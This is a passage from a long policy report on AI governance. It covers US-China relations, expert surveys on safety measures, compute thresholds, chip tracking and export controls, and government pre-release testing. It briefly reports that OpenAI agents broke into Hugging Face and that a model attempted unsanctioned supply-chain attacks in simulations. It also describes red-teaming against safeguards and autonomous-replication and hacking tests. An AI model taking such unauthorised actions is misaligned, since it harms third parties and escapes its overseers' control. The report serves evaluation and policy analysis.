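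Chinese writers say that denying China technology makes agreement less likely. 青原 blames repeated export controls by "certain countries" for a loss of trust that has held back cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. The complaint is self-interested, since China would gain from looser controls whatever it thought about safety, but it may still be accurate. Controls also give China a reason to make its own chips, which would be harder for foreign inspectors to count than chips bought from Nvidia.

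The events of 2026 are consistent with either view. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes the United States easing controls on some AI chips around the time of the May summit, while the two governments began to build institutions to deal with shared vulnerabilities. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that by November analysts thought new American chip restrictions would test the détente. Talks continued under both looser and tighter controls, so denying China chips evidently doesn't prevent talks. Nobody has yet tried to reach a demanding agreement under either set of controls.

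The two policies can probably coexist if the United States makes clear what would end the restrictions. If China could earn more chips by accepting inspections, it would gain more from mutual restraint, so a lower chance of detection would be enough to deter it from cheating. Inspections would have to come first, because China could use the extra chips to cheat. If the United States really aims to keep China behind permanently, China has little reason to sign anything, even if the restrictions are called temporary.

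### What would settle the question

The dispute about detection is the easiest to resolve by experiment. The United States and a friendly country could each run a forbidden training job at a declared data centre and let the other's inspectors look for it. They could also hide a few hundred chips and see whether intelligence agencies found them. If inspectors and agencies caught most of these violations, people who call a pact unenforceable would have to base their case more on the value of winning. If they caught hardly any, supporters of a treaty would need better detection tools before asking the United States or China to depend on it.

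The United States could test China's willingness by making a small, reciprocal offer, such as advance notice of large training runs. Because giving notice is easy, a refusal would be good evidence for people who want to keep China behind, while acceptance would be weaker evidence for a pact. China letting foreign inspectors into one of its data centres would be a better sign, but the United States would have to show it was willing to do the same.

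It is much harder to find out how much leaders value winning, because both governments have reasons to hide it. But better detection would be useful either way. A government that relies on a lead must know how large it is before it can safely slow down, which requires much the same information about Chinese chips and models as a treaty inspector would need.

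## What surveys show about which measures experts support

The best-known advocates of each program are a small part of the AI safety field. Surveys of the rest have found broad agreement on what AI companies should do, but researchers have rarely asked safety experts directly about halts, treaties and chip controls.

### Fifty practices for AI companies

In spring 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 people they considered leading experts to rate 50 practices, and 51 replied (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). About half worked at companies trying to build AGI, and most of the others worked at universities, think tanks or nonprofits. Each practice was worded as something "AGI labs should" do, and respondents rated it from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

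On average, 85 percent of the 51 respondents agreed with each practice and fewer than 5 percent disagreed. For each of seven practices, 50 respondents agreed. These included assessing a model's risks before release, testing it for dangerous capabilities, commissioning outside audits, and red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses.

The only practice without majority support was notifying other labs before deploying a powerful model, which 42 percent agreed labs should do. The most disagreement, 16 percent, was with the idea that labs should avoid deploying models much more capable than any existing ones. That is one of two practices on the list that resemble what people now call pacing. The other, increasing the compute for the largest training runs only gradually, had more support, with 80 percent in favour. Both figures are from three years before the pacing proposals,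 so opinion may have changed a lot since.

The main result would hold even if all 41 people who didn't reply had opposed outside audits, because 54 percent of those invited would still have supported them. The choice of whom to invite is a bigger worry, and the researchers acknowledged that they probably favoured experts they already knew. The 33 respondents who agreed to be named include Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments, and Jason Matheny, who later co-wrote a case for "democratic advantage" in AI. None of them gave MIRI as an affiliation.

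### How general wording produces agreement

One of the 50 statements was that labs should pause development "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected", and 92 percent of respondents agreed. Because respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as "sufficiently" dangerous, someone who thought GPT-4 was already too dangerous could agree, as could someone who expected no model to qualify for twenty years. Schuett and colleagues suspected that such abstract wording had raised agreement, and noted that respondents may also have had different dates in mind.

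The same people were less enthusiastic about practices that involved a government. While 84 percent strongly agreed that labs should commission outside audits before deploying powerful models, only 37 percent strongly agreed that labs should register large training runs with a government body, and about a quarter strongly agreed that labs should notify one before deployment. The researchers thought some respondents were unsure which government body was meant.

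A law that let a government block a release would go much further than one requiring advance notice. It would probably divide these respondents more, but nobody asked them about it. A few might prefer it if they thought notifying an official who has no power to act was pointless.

Fathom's *AI Governance* describes a similar problem in polls of the American public. Almost everyone supports accountability in the abstract, which doesn't help anyone write a law, so Fathom asked people what they would give up to get the future they wanted. A comparable question for AI safety experts might be whether they would delay an American model by six months if a Chinese company would probably take the lead. Experts who all want more testing could easily give different answers.

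### Measures that experts think would work

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts whether 27 measures would reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The results assume that the law requires each measure and competent regulators oversee it, which makes the question more concrete than the one in 2023. But the question is about whether a measure would work, and an expert can think a measure effective but too costly.

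Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information did best, with 70 to 91 percent of experts calling it effective, depending on the risk. Risk assessments before release got 70 to 86 percent, and outside audits got 62 to 87 percent.

Between 51 and 78 percent of respondents thought it would be effective for a third party to set red lines that trigger an immediate halt to development or deployment. That is lower than the 92 percent who agreed in 2023 that labs should pause when they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The comparison is rough, because the two groups answered different questions and a halt may seem an odd remedy for bias, but it suggests that support falls when someone other than the company decides when to stop.

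Only some of the 76 experts surveyed specialised in AI safety, and about 8 percent worked in industry. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so there is reason to read the survey's wording closely. However, the kind of measure the institute most favours did not rank highest.

### Whether moderate measures would be enough

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from many fields about 24 AI risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's ratings and reasons. The experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

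The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies took no further measures specific to AI. With "pragmatic mitigations", five risks stayed above 10 percent, including dangerous AI capabilities and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. The estimate for competition among developers and states fell from about 17 percent to between 5 and 10 percent.

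Supporters of conditional scaling can cite the improvement and supporters of a halt can cite the remaining risk, but neither group can claim the panel's backing, because the experts did not choose among policies for dealing with that risk. An expert could also give a high estimate for a $100 billion loss and still think a halt absurd, since such a loss is far less severe than extinction. The panel did assign the most responsibility for reducing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, which is consistent with any of the programs.

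### Slower development, with or without a pause

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked respondents when people should build AGI, which he defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. They could choose never, "eventually, but not soon", soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible. Most of the AI safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided.

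This is some of the best evidence that safety researchers want more time, but the sample is very small. Field emailed 1,090 people and 111 responded. About 9 percent of them were safety researchers, which is at most ten people, mostly from a single fellowship in Cambridge. "Not soon" could also mean three years or thirty, and the answer does not show whether the delay should come from a law, a treaty or the companies themselves.

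Interviews can show why someone who wants slower progress might still oppose a pause. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Three favoured slowing AI development in some way. When he asked about the field's mistakes, three called pause advocacy bad, and one interviewee supported a pause. Alex Turner said he would prefer a slower natural pace but considered pause proposals a panicked response to baseless fears. He shared part of the pause advocates' aim but rejected a pause as the instrument.

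Nora Belrose opposed a pause partly because researchers would have to test their ideas on weak models. She also wanted to speed up open-source AI, since she worried more about extreme inequality than about AI taking over. She disagrees with most supporters of a halt on both measures.

These counts should not be read as votes, because McLean did not raise a pause with everyone and the other interviewees may have held either view. Nobody from MIRI was available for an interview, and all the interviews took place before the events of 2026 that led company staff to call for the means to slow down.

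### What field leaders would fund

In February 2026, organisers surveyed people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on risks that could end or permanently disempower humanity. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers. The median respondent put the chance of such an outcome before 2100 at 25 percent.

Respondents could choose up to three of 14 fields as most in need of significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US-China relations. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15 percent. Respondents evidently thought influencing institutions was more neglected than technical research, but those who wanted more resources for "policy and governance" may have had different measures in mind, such as a treaty, a testing law or tighter controls on chips.

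The organisers also asked which dangers should get more attention, on a scale from −2 (much less) to 2 (much more). People using AI to seize power scored 0.78. Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14, although respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards giving it more attention. The case for a halt rests mainly on misaligned AI, so this result counts slightly against it. The evidence is weak because the question concerned extra resources, and the most serious danger could already get the most money.

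One respondent wanted slowdowns, pauses and moratoria to be a separate category and would have given it "much more". The questionnaire had no such category, so nobody knows how many others would have agreed.

One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared one cluster's views, given them memos by its leading members, and then polled them. He guessed that the cluster accounted for about 30 percent of thinking on the subject. Another critic listed clusters with different outlooks, including MIRI, PauseAI, academic machine learning and Anthropic, and an attendee estimated that about half of the clusters on that critic's list were decently represented. One of the organisers replied that attendees' votes had determined which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading any. This answers the complaint about the memos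 better than the one about the invitations, which matters because a survey that underrepresents MIRI and PauseAI will underestimate support for a halt.

### National security and foreign-policy experts

Two surveys from mid-2026 sampled other professions. They can show whether AI safety experts' concerns have spread to people who might act on them, but not what the experts want.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners with funding from the Future of Life Institute. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the respondents included former under secretaries, retired generals and former National Security Council officials. They answered between 30 April and 15 July, shortly before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken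 into Hugging Face.

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, asked respondents how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 million people by 2050, and how much risk of catastrophe society should accept for the benefits of AI leadership. Of those who answered both questions, 45 percent put the risk above the level they said society should accept, and another 16 percent put it in the same range as that level.

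IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) attributes to "a majority of national security experts" the view that the pursuit of AI leadership has already become too dangerous. That majority is 61 percent of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both relevant questions, or about 34 people, which is 31 percent of the whole sample. Still, that is a substantial number of officials who might be expected to care most about staying ahead of China. They could favour a slowdown, better testing or tighter security without contradiction, since each might bring the risk back down to a level they accept.

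Support for limits on particular uses of AI varied a lot. 96 percent wanted any decision to use nuclear weapons left to people, but 52 percent supported a red line on AI in mass surveillance. IST also reports that 93 percent of the 42 people who completed a section on cybersecurity favoured mandatory regulation of AI's cyber risks. That group is small, and "mandatory regulation" could mean anything from reporting incidents to licensing models.

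The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), another American think tank, received 362 responses to a survey it sent mainly to its own members. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports that more than 80 percent thought AI governance in 2035 would be closer to fragmented than to coherent. Respondents considered an agreement between the United States and China the most likely route to binding international rules. These forecasts are relevant to whether a halt is feasible, but they do not measure support for one, because a person can want a treaty while expecting governments not to sign it.

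A shorter article on the same survey, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, states that more than 70 percent called a serious accident the most likely trigger for change. But in the full results, more than 70 percent thought that an accident or a binding treaty would make governance more coherent. This finding describes what respondents expected to happen after an accident, not whether they considered an accident the most likely cause of change.

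### Employers and signatures

People who work for AI companies have a stake in many of these answers. The 2023 survey is the best source for checking whether this affects their responses, because Schuett and colleagues compared company staff's answers with everyone else's. The figures below are average ratings on the scale from −2 to 2.

| Practice | Company staff | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Pause if sufficiently dangerous capabilities appear | 1.36 | 1.91 |
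| Register large training runs with a government | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| Notify a government before deployment | 0.55 | 1.23 |
| Publish the results of internal risk assessments | 1.65 | 1.17 |
| Let researchers from other labs examine models | 1.22 | 0.25 |

Company staff were less supportive of stopping work and informing governments, and more supportive of publishing assessments and letting rivals examine their models. This is roughly what one would expect from people who accept scrutiny but want companies to stay in charge. But none of the differences on individual practices was statistically significant, and some don't fit the pattern, such as company staff's weaker support for internal audit teams. Overall, they agreed with the 50 practices more than academics or people in civil society did, so it would be wrong to treat them as opponents of safety measures.

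Signing a statement publicly can have negative consequences for a person, unlike answering an anonymous survey, so a signature is better evidence that someone cares. Almost a quarter of the early signatories of the July 2026 statement on pacing withheld their names, even though two of their employers endorsed it. Signed statements are worse evidence than surveys of how many people agree, because they don't record disagreement.

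A better survey is possible. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, got answers from more than 4,000 AI researchers, so people in the wider profession are willing to respond. Someone could survey a random sample of staff at safety organisations, including MIRI and the companies, and ask about specific proposals, including who could block a release, what evidence they would need, and how much of the American lead could be given up.

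### Measures in order of support

The measures below are ranked by the share of experts who agreed with them in 2023, since that survey covered the most measures. The 2024 figures are available for the measures that Uuk and colleagues prioritized, and show the range across four risks. Small differences in rank mean little with samples this size.

Experts most strongly support measures that companies were already taking. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all working on tests for dangerous capabilities when the 2023 respondents endorsed such tests. Near-unanimity at the top of the list is therefore weak evidence that experts would agree to impose measures that companies resist. There are no comparable figures for the measures in the last row, which most divide the three programs.

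| Rank | Measure | Agreed, 2023 | Rated effective, 2024 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assess risks before release | 98% | 70–86% | Good, but the wording is general |
| 2 | Commission outside audits before release | 98% | 62–87% | Good, but what follows a bad result is open |
| 3 | Protect against espionage | 97% | – | Thin: 38 answers |
| 4 | Report safety incidents | 96% | 70–91% | Good |
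| 5 | Stop when dangerous capabilities appear | 92% | 51–78%, if a third party sets the limit | Fair on the principle, thin on the trigger |
| 6 | Withhold the weights of powerful models unless release is shown to be safe | 84% | – | Thin: one survey, with 14% opposed |
| 7 | Increase training compute only gradually | 80% | – | Thin: one survey, before the pacing debate |
| 8 | Register large training runs with a government | 78% | – | Thin: one survey |
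| 9 | Notify a government before deployment | 73% | – | Thin: one survey |
| 10 | Hold back models far more capable than any existing ones | 57% | – | Thin: 37 answers |
| Unranked | Government power to block a release; a halt by treaty; chip export controls | – | – | No comparable figures |

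## Compute governance in the three programs

Chip export controls, a halt by treaty and many proposals for testing large models all depend on governments knowing who has AI chips and what the owners do with them. All three programs therefore include compute governance, which means using control over chips and data centres, or knowledge of them, to monitor, limit or steer AI development. The programs' supporters want it for different reasons.

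### Why chips are a point of control

A government could try to steer AI through data, algorithms or chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives four reasons for choosing chips. Large training runs are detectable because they often take thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable, meaning a seller can withhold them from a buyer, whereas anyone who learns an algorithm can copy it. Officials can count chips and work out how much computing they can do. Finally, production depends on a few firms: Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the best ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits.

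These properties can give governments visibility (knowledge of who is developing and using advanced AI) and allocation (influence over who builds which systems and when). A government can have visibility without stopping anyone, so people who disagree about whether to stop AI development may all want it.

### Counting the operations in a training run

Many proposed rules would apply only to models whose training took more than a set number of operations. A developer or an inspector can estimate that number from the hardware:

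operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. Chips lose the rest to things like waiting for data. Suppose a company trains a model on 20,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 40 percent is a reasonable utilisation:

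20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6 × 10²⁵

An inspector can check this estimate against the model's size and training data, since training a standard model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens also takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. If the two estimates differed widely, the inspector could ask why.

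The same 20,000 chips would reach three well-known thresholds at very different times:

| Threshold | Where it appears | Time on 20,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Ceiling in the MIRI draft treaty | 35 hours |
| 10²⁵ | The EU's AI Act | 14 days |
| 10²⁶ | The American "diffusion rule" of January 2025 | 145 days |

Training with 8-bit numbers could be up to twice as fast, which is one reason estimates for the same chips differ.

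### Customer checks, registries and devices on the chip

Companies can rent chips instead of buying them, so a training threshold is hard to enforce unless cloud providers know who their customers are. Cloud providers could run "know your customer" checks, as banks already must, on anyone who rents a large cluster. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without such checks the US government cannot know how China is using compute or getting around existing rules.

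A registry would record who owns each chip and where it is. Owners can lie, so lawmakers have looked for ways to confirm a chip's location. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would allow facility inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chip.

Such a signal can work by timing. A trusted server sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away. It therefore can't be in mainland China, which is about 2,000 km away at its nearest point. A slower answer does not prove that the chip is farther away, since the network may be busy. The method also does not show who is using the chip over the internet.

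The chip industry questions whether this is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Still, a trade association has a motive to exaggerate the difficulty, and Foster's account is quite specific.

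The bill's wording may matter more than the engineering. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the Commerce Department could choose just one of the permitted methods. If it chose inspections, the bill would require only that they be "periodic", so a smuggler could move chips back before each visit. The department would also have up to a year to impose the first requirements. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the quoted text supports these points.

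Engineers have proposed more ambitious controls, such as chips that record their work, stop working unless the owner renews a licence, or cannot link into large clusters. Nobody has shown that these controls would withstand tampering by a government with time to take a chip apart in its own laboratory.

### One tool, three purposes

Supporters of each program would use these tools differently.

| Tool | To halt development | To scale under conditions | To keep a national lead |
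|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | A ceiling | A trigger for tests and reports | A way to decide which models to guard from theft |
| Customer checks | Find forbidden runs | Find developers who owe a safety test | Keep Chinese companies off rented chips |
| Registry and location checks | Every large cluster, including American ones | Large clusters at home | Exported chips |
| Devices on the chip | Block or reveal forbidden runs | Confirm what a developer reported | Locate or disable smuggled chips |
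| Export controls | A penalty for staying outside the treaty | Optional | The main instrument |

The conditional-scaling column is the least demanding. A misplaced threshold for testing can do little harm, because a harmless model will pass and the developer will lose some time and money. A misplaced ceiling either stops useful work or allows the model it was meant to prevent.

### American export policy since 2022

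The US government has used export controls more than any of these other tools, and it has changed them often. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of chips that both computed very fast and exchanged data very quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which exchanged data more slowly but was otherwise much like the H100. A year later BIS changed the test to cover the H800. It also required foundries to get a licence before making chips for two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported. Nvidia then designed the H20, a much slower chip, to fit the new limits.

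By then Chinese buyers could also get chips through other countries. The Biden administration responded with the diffusion rule in January 2025, days before leaving office. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that the rule was aimed at diversion through third countries. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

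That decision created a gap because the diffusion rule had moved an existing licence requirement to a different section of the regulations. Since November 2023, sellers had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that BIS then received questions about whether this requirement still applied. BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that it did. Quartz (2026) described the issue as whether Chinese AI companies operating in countries like Malaysia had been able to buy high-end chips in the meantime.

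Policy on direct sales, by contrast, loosened. The administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 but allowed it again that summer in return for a share of Nvidia's revenue. In December President Trump said he would permit sales of the H200, a far better chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January. Officials would consider applications case by case for chips below two limits, one on memory bandwidth and one on "total processing performance". Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The H200 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16), below the limit of 21,000.

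The exporter's sales of a product to China also must not exceed half of its sales of that product to American customers, or delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list any remote users from China and seven other places. A separate part of the rule keeps a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres in other countries, so a Chinese company may find it easier to get a licence for a data centre in Beijing than for one in Malaysia.

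The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that the rule could allow sales of up to a million chips (reported in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026)). Actual sales seem to have been far smaller. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-generation chips in one quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). At about $30,000 each, that would be some 80,000 chips.

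On 16 November 2026 BIS tightened the rules on third countries again. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China, Russia and certain other countries must now identify their end users. Sellers also need additional licences to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The week before, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for possibly diverting chips to China. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that Trump and Xi met three days after the new rule and left their dispute over AI chips unresolved.

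Congress may go further. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for China, having the Commerce Department track chips, and compelling the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers. Negotiators are considering adding the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, whose final text Rehman expects in December.

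### How well the controls have worked

The controls have reduced the number of chips China has, but smugglers still bring in many. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that the chips smuggled into China through 2025 were equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of all the country's AI compute. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000. Epoch AI puts that at a quarter of what China obtained legally or made itself, which implies a legal stock of about 1.2 million. Smuggled chips would then make up between a fifth and somewhat more than half of the total. By the formula above, 660,000 H100s could in principle complete about twenty training runs of 10²⁶ operations every 90 days, though their owners are scattered and also need chips to serve users.

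The evidence comes from several independent sources. CNAS (2025), another American think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, implying a stock of roughly 100,000 H100s in late 2024, though it called the data patchy. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. That is a large gap, even though customs data are often messy. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records to identify direct purchases by universities and research institutions as one of three likely routes.

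Prosecutors have made some progress. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted seventeen defendants charged in six investigations under the Trump administration. But their account of Megaspeed shows how slow enforcement can be. Investigators opened the case in 2024, and Nvidia did not put the company on its "no sell" list until June 2025.

China may get more US compute by renting it from the cloud than by smuggling chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that companies worldwide had about 9 million H100-equivalents available to rent, out of some 20 million sold from 2022 through 2025. Nobody knows how much of that Chinese companies used, but a tenth would exceed the median estimate for smuggling. Rented chips are less useful to China in a crisis because their owners can cut off access, but they train models just as well.

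The controls have been more effective at limiting what China can make. Huawei's output is a few percent of Nvidia's, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. This is the strongest support for the national-lead program's reliance on chips, because a component shortage is much harder to get around than a ban on a finished product.

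Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) say that American pressure could speed up China's move to domestic chips. Some evidence supports this. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's 950PR performs between an H100 and an H200 on some measures, and cites a projection that domestic suppliers would take about half of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026. But that market is short of chips, so half of it may still be a small number, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's designs to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030.

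That makes the H200 decision important. The Institute for Progress notes that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips of the H200's generation. People who want to keep China behind have good reason to see H200 sales to China as undoing much of what the controls achieved.

### Including China or excluding it

A halt requires China to take part in compute governance, while the national-lead program uses compute governance to keep China short of chips. The two programs can use some of the same equipment, but they conflict on at least three points.

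The first is the inventory, because a treaty along MIRI's lines would require owners to declare every large cluster. If a third of China's compute is smuggled, many owners would have to admit buying it, and some would hide it instead. The United States would probably have to offer an amnesty, which would reward the smuggling that its prosecutors are now trying to punish.

Trust in the devices is another problem. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20. A tracking device that only Washington can read is useful for catching smugglers but not for verifying a treaty, since China would want equal access to the results and a chance to examine the design. Engineers could build a device that both sides can check, but the current bills don't require it.

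They also disagree about legal sales. Someone who wants a treaty might prefer that China buy H200s under licence, because the exporter has to record who gets them and who uses them remotely, and those records could go into a future registry. Amodei would rather China had no such chips at all, because they would shrink the US lead. His September essay also asked Washington to crack down on remote access to data centres abroad, as Stan reported.

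There is more common ground on how to measure training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that a group of influential Chinese scholars has also advocated compute thresholds. Negotiators could therefore start with compute as a shared unit, even if they disagreed widely on where to set the threshold.

### Thresholds as a measure of danger

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher and the best-known critic of compute thresholds, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her conclusion that fixed thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail, and lists several ways to get around them. A developer can distil a large model into a smaller one that stays below the threshold, or fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 percent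 of the original training compute.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, reply that thresholds are one tool among many. A regulator would first use them to decide which models to examine more closely, then test what those models can do. Heim and Koessler consider "effective compute", which accounts for better methods, a promising refinement.

This is a good defence of a threshold that triggers tests. It is a much weaker defence of a ceiling, which has no second stage to correct the mistakes of the first. MIRI's researchers accept the point about better methods, which is why their draft restricts research as well as chips.

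A fixed compute threshold also becomes both too lax and too strict over time. Dangerous abilities take less and less compute to reach, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but more developers cross it, which is a reason to raise it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. The supply of chips is growing fast enough for this, since Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. No single number can solve both problems, so regulators would have to revise the threshold regularly or combine it with another measure, such as a model's test results or its number of users.

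Developers can now also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this might let a model trained below a threshold match one trained above it. The effect has limits, because a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual computing might waste most of it. But to count this computing, a regulator would need a threshold that depended on both how developers trained a model and how people used it.

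This objection affects the three programs differently. It weakens the case for using a training threshold to trigger tests, and it means that a halt on training would also have to limit how people run existing models. But it strengthens the case for controlling chips, since long computation at the time of use needs them too. Supporters of a national lead can therefore accept the objection and conclude that denying chips to rivals matters even more.

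Privacy is the other common worry. Governments would learn a lot about who is computing what from customer checks and location signals. This is less serious for a reporting rule at 10²⁶ operations, which would affect the developers of perhaps 81 models by the end of 2028, most of them presumably large companies. The MIRI draft would cover anyone with more than sixteen H100s, including many universities and small firms, and would let inspectors see their work. Its supporters think the danger justifies that. People who only want a threshold that triggers tests don't need to go nearly that far.

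### What the programs share on chips

Supporters of all three programs can agree that governments should know where large amounts of AI compute are and who is using them. This counts as a shared aim rather than a truism because some informed people reject it on grounds of privacy or cost. But supporters of the three programs disagree about what governments should use this information for.

Customer checks, a registry of large clusters and reports of large training runs would also be useful to all three programs. A ceiling on training and a ban on sales to China are separate instruments, because each requires a legal power that the other instruments don't. But a ceiling measures the same thing as a reporting threshold, so a government that had set up reporting would have done much of the technical work for a ceiling.

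The programs' compute thresholds are very different. MIRI would stop a training run at 10²⁴ operations, which 20,000 H100s reach in a day and a half, while the diffusion rule controlled a model's weights only once training reached 10²⁶, which takes the same chips almost five months. A registry of clusters with more than 10,000 chips could be enough to find the largest developers, but it would miss most of the clusters that a halt has to cover.

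## Testing of models by government institutes before release

A compute threshold can identify which models to examine, but someone still has to test what those models can do. Government institutes in Britain and the United States now do some of this testing before release. Supporters of a pause, of responsible scaling and of a national lead can all endorse it, though they want different things to happen when a test finds a dangerous ability.

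### How a test runs

A company gives the institute access to a nearly finished model, and the institute's staff look for abilities that could help someone do large-scale harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years and lists hacking, chemistry and biology among its subjects. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), began with a similar list. Reich, a political philosopher who worked there in 2024, adds nuclear weapons and autonomous replication in the talk *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025). Autonomous replication means a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without help.

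To learn what a model can do, testers need a version that doesn't refuse requests. Developers frequently supply one with weaker safeguards or none, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. Testing this version shows roughly what a thief could do with stolen weights. Testers also try to get round the safeguards when they are on, to see how hard an ordinary customer would have to work for the same help.

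Testers also watch for actions that models take without being asked. In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on.

The institutes share their findings with the company, which decides what to fix. In the United States, evaluators from several agencies also give feedback through a joint task force. Neither institute can itself order a company to hold a model back.

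### Four days with GPT-6.2 Astra

AISI tests models' hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model has to break into without human help. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a 32-step range called The Last Ones, in 3 of its 10 attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, and its designers had left a way in.

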